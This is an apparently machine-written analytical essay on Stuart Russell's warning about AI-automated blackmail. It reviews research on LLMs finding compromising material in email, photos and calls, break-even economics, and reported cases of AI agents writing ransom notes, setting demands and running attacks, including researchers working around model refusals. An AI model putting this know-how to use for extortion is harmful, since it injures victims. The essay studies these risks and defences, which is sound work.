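# Stuart Russell's warning about automated blackmail in Human Compatible

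## What Russell wrote and the evidence he gave

In automated blackmail, software finds something a person wants hidden, contacts that person and demands money or obedience in return for silence, with little or no human work on each victim. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of it in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019). Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) took the existence of *Human Compatible* as proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about. Most of the book is about how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. The warning about blackmail fills one paragraph of chapter 4, on pages 104 and 105 of the Viking edition.

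Extortion is any demand backed by a threat, such as burning down a shop or keeping files locked unless the owner pays. Blackmail is the narrower case in which the threat is to reveal information the victim wants kept hidden. Researchers who test AI models for blackmail use a similar definition. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a paper on what happens to AI models when their training rewards misbehaviour, the instructions for judging a model's response count it as blackmail only if the model contacts the person directly and implies, even with a veiled hint, that personal information will leak unless the person complies. Passing the information to somebody else doesn't count, because that is reporting, with no condition attached. By this test, a surveillance system that sends evidence of tax fraud to the tax office has not blackmailed anyone.

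### The paragraph, claim by claim

Russell starts from a system that understands what a person is doing, "whether by listening, reading, or watching you". He writes that such a system can "easily" spot things the person should not be doing, but he gives no support for "easily". He also does not explain where the recordings and messages come from, though the preceding pages describe plenty of sources.

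A blackmailer needs compromising material, meaning true information that someone would pay or obey to keep hidden, and the phrase "things you should not be doing" also describes this only loosely. Many people would pay to hide an illness, a debt or a love affair that breaks no rule, and plenty of real misconduct is useless to a blackmailer because the culprit's family and employer already know or would not care. A program that could recognise wrongdoing would still have to work out which facts a particular person wants hidden and from whom, a step Russell does not discuss in his paragraph.

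Next, the system "will enter into correspondence" with its target to extract as much money as it can. "Correspondence" suggests an exchange of messages, perhaps with bargaining, rather than the same letter sent to everyone. To get the largest possible sum, the software has to estimate what each victim can afford and how far it can push before the victim gives up and goes to the police. In a parenthesis, Russell adds a second use, coercing behaviour, for cases where the goal is political control or espionage. He implies the threat itself with the word "blackmail" but never spells it out.

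Russell's warning differs from older fears about spying because it involves reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. In testimony published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell describes it as learning from positive and negative numerical rewards for good and bad behaviour. He gives Arthur Samuel's draughts program as the earliest success. It had learned to beat Samuel by the time it appeared on television in 1956. The reward signal measures how well an action turned out. In draughts it can be as simple as a win or a loss, and in the blackmail scenario it is the money received.

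In rough outline, the program would pick a person and a piece of compromising material, write a message and name a sum. It would record a reward of 2,000 if the victim paid $2,000, and zero if the victim ignored the message. It would then adjust itself to make the choices that came before large payments more likely. Over many victims it could learn whom to approach, which kinds of secret people pay to hide, what tone to take and how much to ask. Russell expects AI systems to "improve rapidly" both at identifying misbehaviour and at profiting from it.

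Russell calls money the "perfect reward signal" but does not argue for the claim. Money is attractive as a signal because a payment is already a number, needs no human to grade it and measures exactly what the criminal wants. Russell gives no evidence on whether victims pay often enough, and soon enough, for a program to learn much from them.

The passage sits in a chapter on misuse because an automated blackmailer would do harm by working as its owner intended. Elsewhere in the book Russell worries about machines that pursue the wrong objective. His standard example, on pages 8 and 9, is the social media algorithm that maximises clicks and, in doing so, learns to change its users' preferences so that they become easier to predict. This harm comes from a gap between what the algorithm maximises and what people want from it. Better methods for aligning software with its operator's wishes would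 not prevent automated blackmail and would make it more effective.

### Where the warning sits in the chapter

Russell opens chapter 4 by conceding that ill-intentioned people invent new misuses of AI so quickly that the chapter will probably be out of date before it is printed. He then discusses the Stasi, the secret police of East Germany, under the heading "The automated Stasi". By some estimates, more than a quarter of working-age adults informed for the Stasi, and its paper files ran to about twenty billion pages. The incoming information began to exceed what any human organisation could handle. Russell argues that AI removes this limit, so under a regime that uses it for control, it will be as if every citizen had a personal Stasi operative around the clock. In freer countries, he writes, companies already collect and sell records of people's purchases, calls, movements, employment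 and health, and software can combine these records into a fairly complete picture of a person's life.

The following section, "Controlling your behavior", begins with blackmail. Russell writes that once the surveillance exists, the next step for those who run it is to change how people act, and that blackmail is "one rather crude method" of doing so. He gives it one paragraph, using it mainly as the obvious case that leads into gentler or more diffuse methods, which he treats at greater length. These are feeding people selected information and immediately measuring whether each message worked, fabricating realistic video and audio (deepfakes), flooding websites with false accounts, and, for governments, directly rewarding and punishing citizens according to their recorded behaviour.

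On pages 107 to 110, Russell proposes a right to mental security, meaning the right to live in a largely true information environment. The measures he discusses under this right all concern falsehood. They include professional standards and licensing for fact-checkers, modelled on notaries; hotel review sites that accept reviews only from guests who booked and paid through the site; codes of conduct for news outlets; and penalties for creating fictitious recordings of real people. None of these measures would hinder a blackmailer who holds a genuine recording. The threat works because the material is true, and better fact-checking would, if anything, make a true accusation more believable.

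Russell comes close to a safeguard against blackmail on page 109, where he notes that many countries and US states forbid recording telephone calls without permission. Such laws limit how much compromising material exists, but he cites them only as a precedent for punishing fabricated recordings. He therefore offers no remedy for blackmail in the section where he answers the rest of "Controlling your behavior".

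### Is the warning about scale?

Russell's paragraph gives no figures for how many people automated systems might blackmail, how much money they might take or what each attempt would cost. He does not say when he expects such systems, except to recall that in 2015 he thought they "might soon become feasible". He also does not write that blackmail would happen "at scale".

Russell defines the related word "scalable" on page 112, in a discussion of autonomous weapons. He calls a process scalable if multiplying its output by a million takes little more than multiplying the hardware by a million. Google can answer about five billion searches a day because computers do the work. Autonomous weapons are also scalable because no person has to supervise each one, whereas a remotely piloted drone needs a pilot.

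It is still fair to read the blackmail passage as implying scale. If software does the watching, choosing and writing, then by Russell's own definition more computers mean more victims. The comparison with the Stasi supports this reading, because the Stasi was limited by the labour of reading and acting on what it gathered. The reinforcement learning argument nearly requires scale, because a program learns very little from contacting ten people and receiving one payment, and it needs a great many attempts to improve rapidly.

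Other writers have made the general argument explicitly. *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, a law essay that cites Russell and Norvig's textbook, describes how AI has taken over successive stages of surveillance from people. Listening in on telephone calls once required one listener per call; with voice recognition, one computer could monitor thousands. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report published the year before *Human Compatible*, applies similar reasoning to cyberattacks. Attackers had faced a trade-off between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each one, and automation would ease it. The report's example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message for one particular victim. Personalised blackmail involves the same trade-off and takes, if anything, more work per victim.

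In *AI and Spying*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance from spying. Surveillance, in his sense, has already gone from manual and individual to bulk and mass, but spying has lagged behind because somebody still has to listen to the output of a wiretap or hidden microphone and make sense of it. A blackmailer needs spying in this sense. Location records and purchase histories may be plentiful, but someone or something must notice that together they reveal a secret. Russell's scenario depends on software taking over that work.

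Besides more hardware, a blackmailer needs a safe way to collect the money and some protection from the police, and Russell discusses neither.

### An anecdote and a Trojan

For the idea that any of this had left the realm of speculation, Russell relies on a conversation and a piece of malware.

Early in 2015, Russell told a computer security expert that reinforcement learning could soon make automated blackmail practical. The expert, he reports, "laughed and said it was already happening". Russell does not name the expert or cite any case, criminal group or program that the expert had in mind. It is also unclear what "it" refers to. The expert may have meant the full scheme Russell proposed, with software that learns from the money it collects, but could equally have meant something much more limited, with criminals using scripts to threaten people in bulk.

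Russell's own view of the technology favours the weaker reading. In a 2020 Carnegie Council podcast, recorded a few months after the book appeared, he explained that machines did not understand language. He said they "can't read your emails or listen to your conversations" and extract an understanding of what is going on. If that was true in 2020, no system in 2015 could have found secrets by understanding what people wrote and said. The remark is also hard to reconcile with page 104 of the book, where Russell writes that AI systems are increasingly able to understand the content of speech, text and video. The paragraph on blackmail is more defensible as a conditional forecast of what would follow once machines had that understanding than as a description of 2015 or 2019.

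The expert's view has some merit, because software can find some secrets without understanding anything. A program that switches on a webcam while its owner is visiting a pornographic site has a fair chance of recording something embarrassing. Simple software of this sort could have been in use in 2015, and that would not contradict anything Russell said in 2020.

Russell cites Delilah, malware that roughly fits his description of automated blackmail. He calls it the "first blackmail bot to be widely publicized" and says it was identified in July 2016. His source, given in note 5 on page 308, is a blog post by Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner. Litan was reporting findings from Diskin Advanced Technologies, an Israeli threat intelligence company.

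Delilah was a Trojan, a malicious program that people install without realising what it is. According to Litan's *Have you met Delilah?* (2016), victims downloaded it from popular adult and gaming sites. Once installed, it gathered personal information, including details of the victim's family and workplace, and a plug-in let criminals film the victim through the webcam. The criminals aimed to recruit insiders by pressuring employees to work against their own companies. They typically told victims to use a VPN and the anonymity network Tor, and to delete their browser history, probably to remove traces.

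Delilah did automate the collection of compromising material, but the rest of the operation looks quite unlike Russell's scenario. Litan reports that such bots "still require a high level of human involvement" to identify and rank the people whom criminals could extort into serving as insiders at desirable companies. Criminals who lacked the skills to manipulate victims could hire others to help. The software was also unreliable. Although it was meant to stay hidden, it sometimes produced error messages when it tried to use the webcam, and it took so many screenshots that infected computers kept freezing, at times for more than ten seconds. Litan doesn't mention machine learning. The criminals wanted stolen company data, which is closer to the espionage in Russell's parenthesis than to the cash payments that his argument about learning depends on.

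Press coverage at the time gives little reason to rate Delilah more highly. The Register's *Extortion trojan watches until crims find you doing something dodgy* reported Diskin's view that criminals would need intense social engineering skills to pick out people they could extort or persuade. It added that ordinary remote access Trojans could already activate webcams, log keystrokes and download browser histories, so a skilled criminal could do much the same without Delilah. IT World Canada's *Warning* described Delilah as still "in the works".

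All three accounts, including SecurityWeek's *New Trojan Helps Attackers Recruit Insiders*, rest on Litan and Diskin, so the public evidence consists of one company's findings, passed on by one analyst. Diskin said that Delilah was circulating only among closed hacker groups. That would explain why others had not examined it then, but no other firm appears to have published a technical analysis since. None of the accounts identifies a victim.

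Russell carefully claims only that Delilah was the first blackmail bot to be widely publicised. But because he mentions it directly after the expert's laugh, readers will probably take it as an example of what the expert meant, a system that learns how to blackmail. Delilah was a spying tool for human blackmailers. Neither Delilah nor the anecdote shows that anyone had built the system Russell describes.

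### Retellings and later statements

Summaries of the book tend to reduce the passage to the term "automated blackmail". One summary, written for people who follow AI safety research, only lists it as a possible misuse alongside automated surveillance, lethal autonomous weapons and fake news. It leaves out the learning loop, which was most of what was new in Russell's version.

An opinion piece in Mind Matters (2026) retells a television episode with a similar scenario, in which blackmailers trick a young man into installing malware, film him through his webcam and then control him by text message. The piece argues that an AI agent could easily do the same by sending out many phishing links and recording anyone who clicks. The software in the episode, like Delilah, breaks into a computer and waits for something to record, whereas Russell's system reads what surveillance has already collected,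 which would expose even people who never clicked on a bad link.

Russell's July 2023 testimony to the US Senate covers bias, manipulation by social media algorithms, disinformation, deepfakes and job losses among the risks of existing systems, but does not mention blackmail. Neither does *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he submitted to a Senate forum that December. Its closest example is a demonstration at that year's Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, where a large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text, which can read and write ordinary language) carried out a phishing attack on a fictional Harvard student. The model wrote and sent a letter about problems with registration and fees, with a link to a convincing login page designed to capture passwords. Unlike blackmail, where the victim knows what is happening, this kind of deception works only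 while the victim fails to notice it.

Both Senate documents describe several capabilities that someone could combine to build an automated blackmailer. Russell points out that AI systems can already send email, buy services online and hire people to carry out tasks, and he expects fully automated online businesses soon. He also lists behaviours that should lead to a system's removal from the market. These include breaking into other computers, which would cover software that steals the secrets it threatens to reveal. The list also includes defamation of real individuals, but defamation means false statements, so it doesn't cover a threat to publish the truth, and neither does the right to mental security.

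Russell later made the learning argument in a more general form. In his slides for *Safe AI* (2023), a talk on AI and cybersecurity, he wrote that manipulation is "an inevitable consequence" of reinforcement learning whenever the rewards depend on how humans respond. The slide is about social media, where the response is a click. The same reasoning would apply to blackmail, where the response is a payment, but the slides don't mention blackmail.

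## Can AI find compromising material cheaply?

Blackmail has usually been a small-scale crime because secrets are expensive to find. Somebody has to follow the target, open letters or pay an informant, and many targets have nothing they would pay to hide. Greatrix (2020), in *AI enabled future crime*, explains that blackmail is worthwhile only if the victim will pay more to suppress the evidence than it cost to acquire. A politician or a rich heir might meet that condition, but an ordinary office worker rarely would, since a few weeks of a detective's time could cost more than the worker had to give. Russell's claim that software can "easily" spot things people should not be doing matters mainly because it implies that finding secrets would cost less.

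Greatrix was describing an exercise by the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London. In February 2019, some months before *Human Compatible* came out, the centre brought 31 people together for two days to rate crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Fourteen were academics, ten came from the police, defence and government, and seven came from companies. In small groups, they compared the crimes on harm to victims, profit to the criminal, achievability and difficulty of stopping. The organisers then added achievability to difficulty of stopping, and harm to profit, and took the lower sum as the crime's overall score, so a crime could rank near the top only if it was both likely to succeed and damaging.

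Large-scale blackmail was among the six crimes of greatest concern on a list of 18. The participants imagined AI searching social media, email logs, browser histories and phone contents for each person's weak points and tailoring a threat to them. They rated the profit high, because a low success rate is enough when attempts are cheap. They also thought the crime would be hard to stop, because victims don't want to come forward. They rated the harm as average, since it falls mostly on individuals. They rated achievability relatively low, because the scheme needed a lot of data and several AI techniques working together.

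These ratings are informed guesses, and the organisers called the results speculative. The reason for the low achievability rating has since weakened. In 2019 a blackmailer would have needed separate systems to interpret text, images and speech. Some large language models (LLMs) now handle all three.

### Broad attacks and deep attacks

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) tested how well LLMs do this kind of searching. The paper, by eight researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the same trade-off between reach and tailoring as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It calls an attack broad if it hits millions of people in the same way and takes a little from each, and deep if it puts a lot of effort into one valuable target, such as a bank.

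Ransomware, the typical broad attack, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It works on nearly everyone because few people are willing to lose their files. Many gangs now practise double extortion, also threatening to publish the files, but they choose what to release by fairly simple methods and often threaten to dump gigabytes at a time. Carlini and colleagues argue that any particular person would probably pay more for something other than getting the files back. Some victims have backups, and the same computer may hold something far more valuable to the attacker, but finding it has required reading everything.

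They put the economics in a simple formula:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a weakness and building the attack

The attacker pays for the last item once, so it matters less as the number of victims grows. But the attacker has to pay to search for a secret again with every new person, so adding victims doesn't reduce the search cost per victim. This explains why ransomware could spread so widely while blackmail remained small-scale, manual work. An LLM that does the reading for a few dollars lowers this search cost. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* makes the broader argument that AI both lowers the cost of cybercrime and raises the value of each attack.

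### Reading Enron's mail

For their main experiment, Carlini and colleagues used about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails have long been public, and researchers often use them because large collections of real private correspondence are hard to get.

They first looked for secrets with a recognisable form, such as passwords and credit card numbers. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70 per cent of the items it flagged were genuine. An LLM found more than 600, with over 95 per cent genuine. Running the tool on the whole collection cost $1.50, while the cheapest LLMs cost roughly $60 to $100. Passwords are useful to a thief, but hardly anyone would pay to stop a stranger from publishing an old one.

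The second test is much closer to Russell's scenario. The researchers divided the emails into 150 partly overlapping collections, one for each employee, and gave each collection to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They prompted the model to describe everyone the employee was emailing, without mentioning affairs or blackmail. For one options trader, the output identified one correspondent as apparently the trader's wife, because the two discussed groceries and errands and exchanged affectionate messages. It described a coworker as someone the trader was flirting with and meeting secretly, and included the conclusion that "this appears to be an extramarital affair". The researchers report that this was correct.

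The model had to combine hints scattered across the trader's emails, including innocent ones about groceries, so no keyword search would have produced that answer. In 2020 Russell still thought machines could not do this. Five years later, a commercially available model did it with an office worker's email and found the kind of fact blackmailers have long used.

Processing the whole collection would not have been cheap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only model the researchers tried that could find the affair reliably, would have cost several thousand dollars. Divided among 150 people, that is still little compared with the cost of human labour. The collection averages more than 3,300 emails per employee, so a person who spent ten seconds on each would need over nine hours to read a mailbox of that size, and would also have to remember enough to connect the emails.

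### Photographs and telephone calls

One of the researchers contributed 540 photographs taken on a phone during 2024. An openly available vision model described each picture, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarised the descriptions. The summary identified family members, with dates of birth, addresses and professions from scanned documents, and listed the researcher's personal and professional trips. It also included medical information from a scanned invoice, which a blackmailer would most likely have wanted more than the rest.

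A much larger image search went less well. Carlini and colleagues took a million random pictures from a public collection of web images and used another model to look for sensitive ones. It flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but 187 of these were harmless, such as stock photos and pictures of mock credit cards. Only 12 contained real sensitive financial information. At the researchers' estimate of about one cent per image, the search would have cost around $10,000, or more than $800 for each genuine financial document. But most people don't post their financial records publicly, so random web images are a poor place to look for them. Searching the 540 private photographs at the same price would have cost $5.40.

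Telephone calls gave the best return. The researchers ran 680 recordings of Enron business calls and meetings, about 23 hours of audio, through a Google model that could process sound. For at most $15, or $5 per incriminating conversation, the model found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, as well as some secret codes and comments about illegal acts. In one conversation, which the model flagged as possible market manipulation, a speaker asks colleagues to "get a little creative" and invent a reason for an unscheduled shutdown. But Enron's traders are notorious for manipulating energy markets, so recordings from a more typical company would probably contain much less incriminating material.

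LLMs also make it easier to search in languages the attacker cannot read. When the researchers translated a sample of Enron documents, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in the Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin versions, less than a tenth of its English result. The LLM's count varied by no more than 6 per cent between languages. Passwords are easier to identify than evidence of an affair, but the result suggests that a gang could search the private messages of people whose language none of its members speak.

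### When would it pay?

The cost of reading strongly affects how much a blackmailer must demand to break even. Suppose that reading 150 mailboxes costs $3,000, which is roughly the cost in the Enron experiment. Suppose also, for illustration, that this yields one usable secret and that one victim in ten pays. The blackmailer must then read 1,500 mailboxes for each payment, at a cost of $30,000, so the average demand has to be $30,000 just to cover the reading. Few people could raise that much quickly. If reading cost a hundredth as much, the average demand would only have to be $300.

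The break-even demand is the cost of reading one mailbox, divided by the share of mailboxes that contain a usable secret and by the share of victims who pay. The two shares matter as much as the price of the AI. If three mailboxes in 150 held a usable secret, the break-even demand would fall from $30,000 to $10,000. Nobody has measured either share for this kind of blackmail. The calculation also leaves out the cost of getting into the mailboxes, dealing with victims and collecting the money safely.

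Prices have fallen a hundredfold before. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, identified passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. They also cite an estimate that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. If prices kept falling at those rates after the paper appeared in May 2025, the break-even demand in the example would be between about $800 and $9,400 by December 2026. This wide range is extrapolated from a past trend, not calculated from current prices. Newer models have also long overtaken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a blackmailer would no longer depend on the one model that could do the job in 2025.

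Some signs suggest that criminals have noticed this use of AI. The ransomware gang TITAN claims that its AI, running on the gang's own machines, sorts up to 700 gigabytes of stolen files in under an hour, according to *ИИ-вымогатели* (Самусенко, 2026), though gangs have a motive to exaggerate. WeLiveSecurity's *AI-powered OSINT*, from the security company ESET, warns more generally that criminals can now research potential victims more cheaply and easily.

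People now leave behind far more data than an Enron employee did in 2001, which makes a blackmailer's search more expensive. Searching a phone with 20,000 photographs would cost $200 at one cent each, not counting messages. The cost of searching one person's data will fall only if prices drop faster than the amount of data grows.

### Access, errors and missing numbers

None of these costs include getting the data in the first place. For the blackmail scenario, Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls the victim's computer, for instance because the victim ran an untrusted program. Russell makes a similar assumption, since his blackmailer grows out of surveillance that governments and companies already carry out. Ordinary criminals have to break in first, and cheaper reading does not make breaking in easier.

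Breaking in may be getting easier, though. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Get Ready for a Catastrophic Leak That Reveals All Your Messages*, cites figures from the credit rating firm Moody's showing that attackers took an average of about 700 days to exploit a known security flaw in 2020 and roughly 44 days in 2025. A break-in at a company that stores messages for millions of people could supply material on all of them at once, making the cost per person very small.

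It's harder to judge how often the search would succeed. The Enron experiment produced one striking find, which isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Nobody knows how many secrets the 150 mailboxes contained, so we can't tell how many the model missed. Carlini and colleagues warn against reading much into the counts, because people used email differently in about 2002. Today the evidence of an affair would probably be in a messaging app. The emails have also been public for so long that the model may have been trained on some of them, which would make them easier to interpret than a stranger's mail. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the phone photographs, which were private and recent, but they came from one person who had agreed to take part.

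Models also produce false accusations. Carlini and colleagues argue that such errors matter less to criminals than to honest users. A hospital can't use software that gives one patient in ten a made-up diagnosis, but an attacker whose attempts fail 10 per cent of the time loses only about 10 per cent of the income. This is largely right for blackmail, because a false accusation mostly harms the person accused. But the 10 per cent error rate is optimistic. In the search of web images, about 94 per cent of the pictures flagged as financially sensitive were false alarms, and the researchers had to check them by hand. A blackmailer who did the same would have to do some of the work that automation was supposed to remove. One who skipped the checking would threaten many people with nothing to hide, who could go to the police without fear of exposure.

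The experiment also could not show whether the trader would have paid to hide the affair, because the trader's wife may already have known about it.

### Possible defences

Some existing ransomware protection looks for programs that suddenly encrypt large numbers of files, so it would not detect software that only reads files and copies out a few of them. Carlini and colleagues suggest tools that detect and block programs searching a device for personal information. They also suggest watching for programs that run an LLM on the device, because an attacker who could not run one there would have to send the documents elsewhere for analysis, which is slower and easier to notice. They present these measures as ways to slow attackers down and do not expect them to solve the problem.

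AI companies could also monitor customers' use of their models to find people mining stolen data. Most of the experiments used models that run on their developers' servers, where such monitoring is possible. It has no effect on someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately, as TITAN says it does with its own system. The models' built-in refusals were a weak barrier too. In a separate test on scanned government files, the model declined only 1,067 of nearly 84,000 pages after the researchers had worked around the refusals.

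Carlini and colleagues also hope that LLMs will protect users by detecting new kinds of attack. They add that attackers could learn to fool the defending model, and that people who trusted it too much might be more exposed as a result.

### Malware with a list of words

*Not Safe for Work*, published by the security company Proofpoint in September 2025, describes Stealerium, a malicious program that finds compromising material without AI. It has been freely available since 2022, supposedly for educational purposes, and steals passwords, banking details, chat messages and much else. It also checks the titles of open web pages against a list of words associated with pornography, which the criminal operating it can change. When it finds a match, it takes a screenshot and a webcam photo.

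Proofpoint thinks criminals are likely to use the pictures for sextortion, which is extortion by threatening to release sexual images or information. Ars Technica's *Sextortion with a twist* (2025) describes the program as turning a "relatively manual crime into an automated feature". The program automates capturing the images, but somebody still has to contact the victim and make the demand. According to TechSpot, a Proofpoint researcher told reporters that such automation was "pretty much unheard of". TechSpot also mentions a similar campaign against French speakers in 2019. Criminals sent out Stealerium in campaigns of a few hundred to tens of thousands of emails, but when the news broke, researchers had not identified anyone blackmailed with its pictures.

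Stealerium automates more of the search than Delilah, the 2016 Trojan that Russell cites, which left people to work out who was worth pressuring. But its method is very crude. A matching word might appear in the title of a news article or a page of medical advice, and the program cannot detect whether the user would be ashamed or amused. It also finds only one kind of secret. Word matching works for pornography because viewing it leaves a predictable trace in a predictable place. The trader's affair left no such trace, and neither do most of the things people hide from a spouse or an employer.

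How much AI the scenario needs therefore depends on how ambitious the blackmailer is. A blackmailer who settles for one common embarrassment can collect evidence of it from many people with a list of words and a webcam, at almost no cost per person. Finding what each person most wants hidden, which is closer to what Russell had in mind, requires software that understands what people write and say. Such software existed by 2025, but Carlini and colleagues judged that the attacks they demonstrated were probably still too expensive to be profitable.

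## Making the demand and learning from payments

Russell also expected software to write to victims, name a price and collect the money, and to get better at this by learning from what victims paid. The evidence that AI can make the demand is much stronger than the evidence that it learns from payments.

### The extortion of 17 organisations

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A criminal stole data from organisations in several countries using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing code and running commands. Anthropic counts at least 17 potential victims in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data rather than encrypting it, so this was blackmail in the strict sense.

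The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. It contained a cover story about authorised security testing, attack methods and rules for choosing targets. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped during live break-ins, collected passwords and sorted the stolen records. Anthropic says Claude Code also made some of the strategic decisions, including which data to take.

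Claude analysed each victim's stolen financial data to work out how much to demand. It wrote ransom notes that cited the organisation's finances and number of employees and made threats based on the regulations in its industry. The notes appeared when the victims' machines started up, and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours with penalties that increased over time. Anthropic gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in its detailed account, but says in its summary that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000, so the top figure is uncertain.

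Claude also drew up "profit plans" listing different ways to make money from the same data. In a simulated example published by Anthropic, the options included demanding money from the organisation and selling the data. Another was to threaten major donors with disclosure of their donations, with a suggested price range per person. The donor option is the closest the case comes to Russell's scenario, but Anthropic doesn't report that the criminal tried it. The example also includes an estimate of the chance that direct extortion would succeed, but there is no sign that the estimate was based on earlier payments.

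Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. The published account supports this only as far as the ransom note. It leaves out who answered the victims' emails, whether anyone bargained and whether anyone paid. Anthropic could see what the criminal asked Claude to do, but would not ordinarily have had access to the criminal's inbox or Bitcoin wallet.

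### A prototype mistaken for a crime

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, tried to remove the human operator. Their prototype, built at New York University, is a small program containing instructions in ordinary English. Once on a victim's computer, it sends these instructions to an LLM, which writes the attack code on the spot. In four phases, the program surveys the machine, looks for sensitive files, attacks them and writes a ransom note. In the third, the LLM chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy the files.

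The researchers tested two open models from OpenAI on a simulated personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. Each machine held between 200 and 500 files, ten of them sensitive. On the personal computer the smaller model identified 78 per cent of the sensitive files and the larger one 83 per cent. Names such as "Prescription_History_Export.csv" must have made this easier. Both models always chose to steal the files on the personal computer, the option a blackmailer would want. The smaller model succeeded in only five of its ten runs and the larger one in seven.

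Every run produced a ransom note, which typically greeted the victim by name, listed sensitive files and explained why they mattered. Raz and colleagues describe the notes as consistently personalised, which seems overstated. In the run they examine most closely, the larger model refused to write code to read the files, and its note contained no personal details. That model extracted the files' contents in only two of its ten runs on the personal computer, so some of its notes probably relied on little more than file names. The researchers judged the notes themselves and did not test whether anyone would pay.

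A complete run cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices. People still wrote the instructions, supplied the Bitcoin address and put the program on the machine. Raz and colleagues explicitly left out negotiation and payment, though they suggest that someone could add a negotiation module.

The university team uploaded the prototype during testing to VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files for scanning, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The security company ESET (2025) found samples there, named them PromptLock and announced them as the first known AI-powered ransomware. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned of its mistake two days later. ESET then added a correction describing PromptLock as a proof of concept, but stood by the label "first known case of AI-powered ransomware". PromptLock had no known victims, and reports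 that it was circulating among criminals were wrong.

### An agent that could not collect

A real attack came a year later. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an operation that the security company Sysdig considers the first documented case of an LLM running a ransomware attack from beginning to end. The AI agent broke into one server and used it to attack another, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. When one of its logins failed, it found the cause and issued a working fix 31 seconds later. It then left a ransom demand in the database with a Bitcoin address and a contact email.

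The demand was badly flawed. The agent generated a random encryption key, printed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address is a standard example from developer documentation, which an LLM could easily have reproduced from its training data. The address also works and has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark can't tell whether the operator controlled it or any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

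People had a larger role than "end-to-end" suggests. Clark later clarified that a human set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chose the victim, according to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*. Aaron Walton, of the security company Expel, thought the operator looked distinctly unskilled, according to Scholes (2026) in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*. JADEPUFFER shows that an AI agent can carry out most of an attack for someone with little expertise, though it may have been useless as a way of making money.

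In other cases from late 2026, attackers also used AI mainly for the break-in. Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, reports that the gang behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave AI agents stolen credentials and let them move through victims' networks. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, infers from the timing of commands in an attack on British schools that a person and a model divided the work. Retries came 40 to 101 seconds apart however much the command had changed, while new tasks took minutes to begin. That timing would fit a person choosing each step and a model handling the failures, but Baciu had no access to the attacker's machine and could not confirm it.

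### Setting the price and bargaining

The TITAN gang, which claims to sort stolen files with its own AI, says it also uses the AI to set ransoms. According to Самусенко, TITAN's operators say the system finds the files that would most damage a company's reputation, looks for signs of tax evasion and calculates the largest ransom the victim could certainly pay. The Russian security company Positive Technologies relayed these claims in October 2026, in an article that also recommended the company's own data protection products. TITAN benefits if victims believe it has found their worst secrets and knows what they can afford.

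Leaked chats from another gang, The Gentlemen, are somewhat better evidence of interest in the idea, because the members were not writing for the public. They discussed using their own AI models to find valuable files and put more pressure on victims, but this doesn't show that they built such a system.

*Ransomware’s new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims* (Snape, 2026) reports that lawyers at the firm Kennedys had begun to see established gangs send victims AI-generated analyses of their legal risks during negotiations. One analysis cited the maximum possible fines without considering what kind of data was involved or what might reduce the penalty. The lawyers said the tactic was not yet widespread, and they did not know how the gangs produced the analyses or whether the gangs had the documents the analyses described.

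A prepared analysis is still very different from the correspondence Russell imagined, in which software would answer objections and decide when to accept less. None of these cases documents AI bargaining with a victim on its own. In one recent case, the criminals could not keep up with victims who wanted to pay. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries a Reuters account of an American company that tried to pay a ransomware gang. Guy Segal, head of the security company Sygnia, said the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently."

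That exchange took place during a surge in attacks. Most of the 16 firms Reuters surveyed reported dramatic increases in breaches in October 2026, which many put at 30 to 100 per cent. Sophos and Huntress saw no rise, however, and Rapid7 said the number of severe incidents was level. If AI is helping gangs break in faster, negotiation and collection may now be what limits them, which would give them a strong reason to automate those steps too.

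### Organisations and individuals

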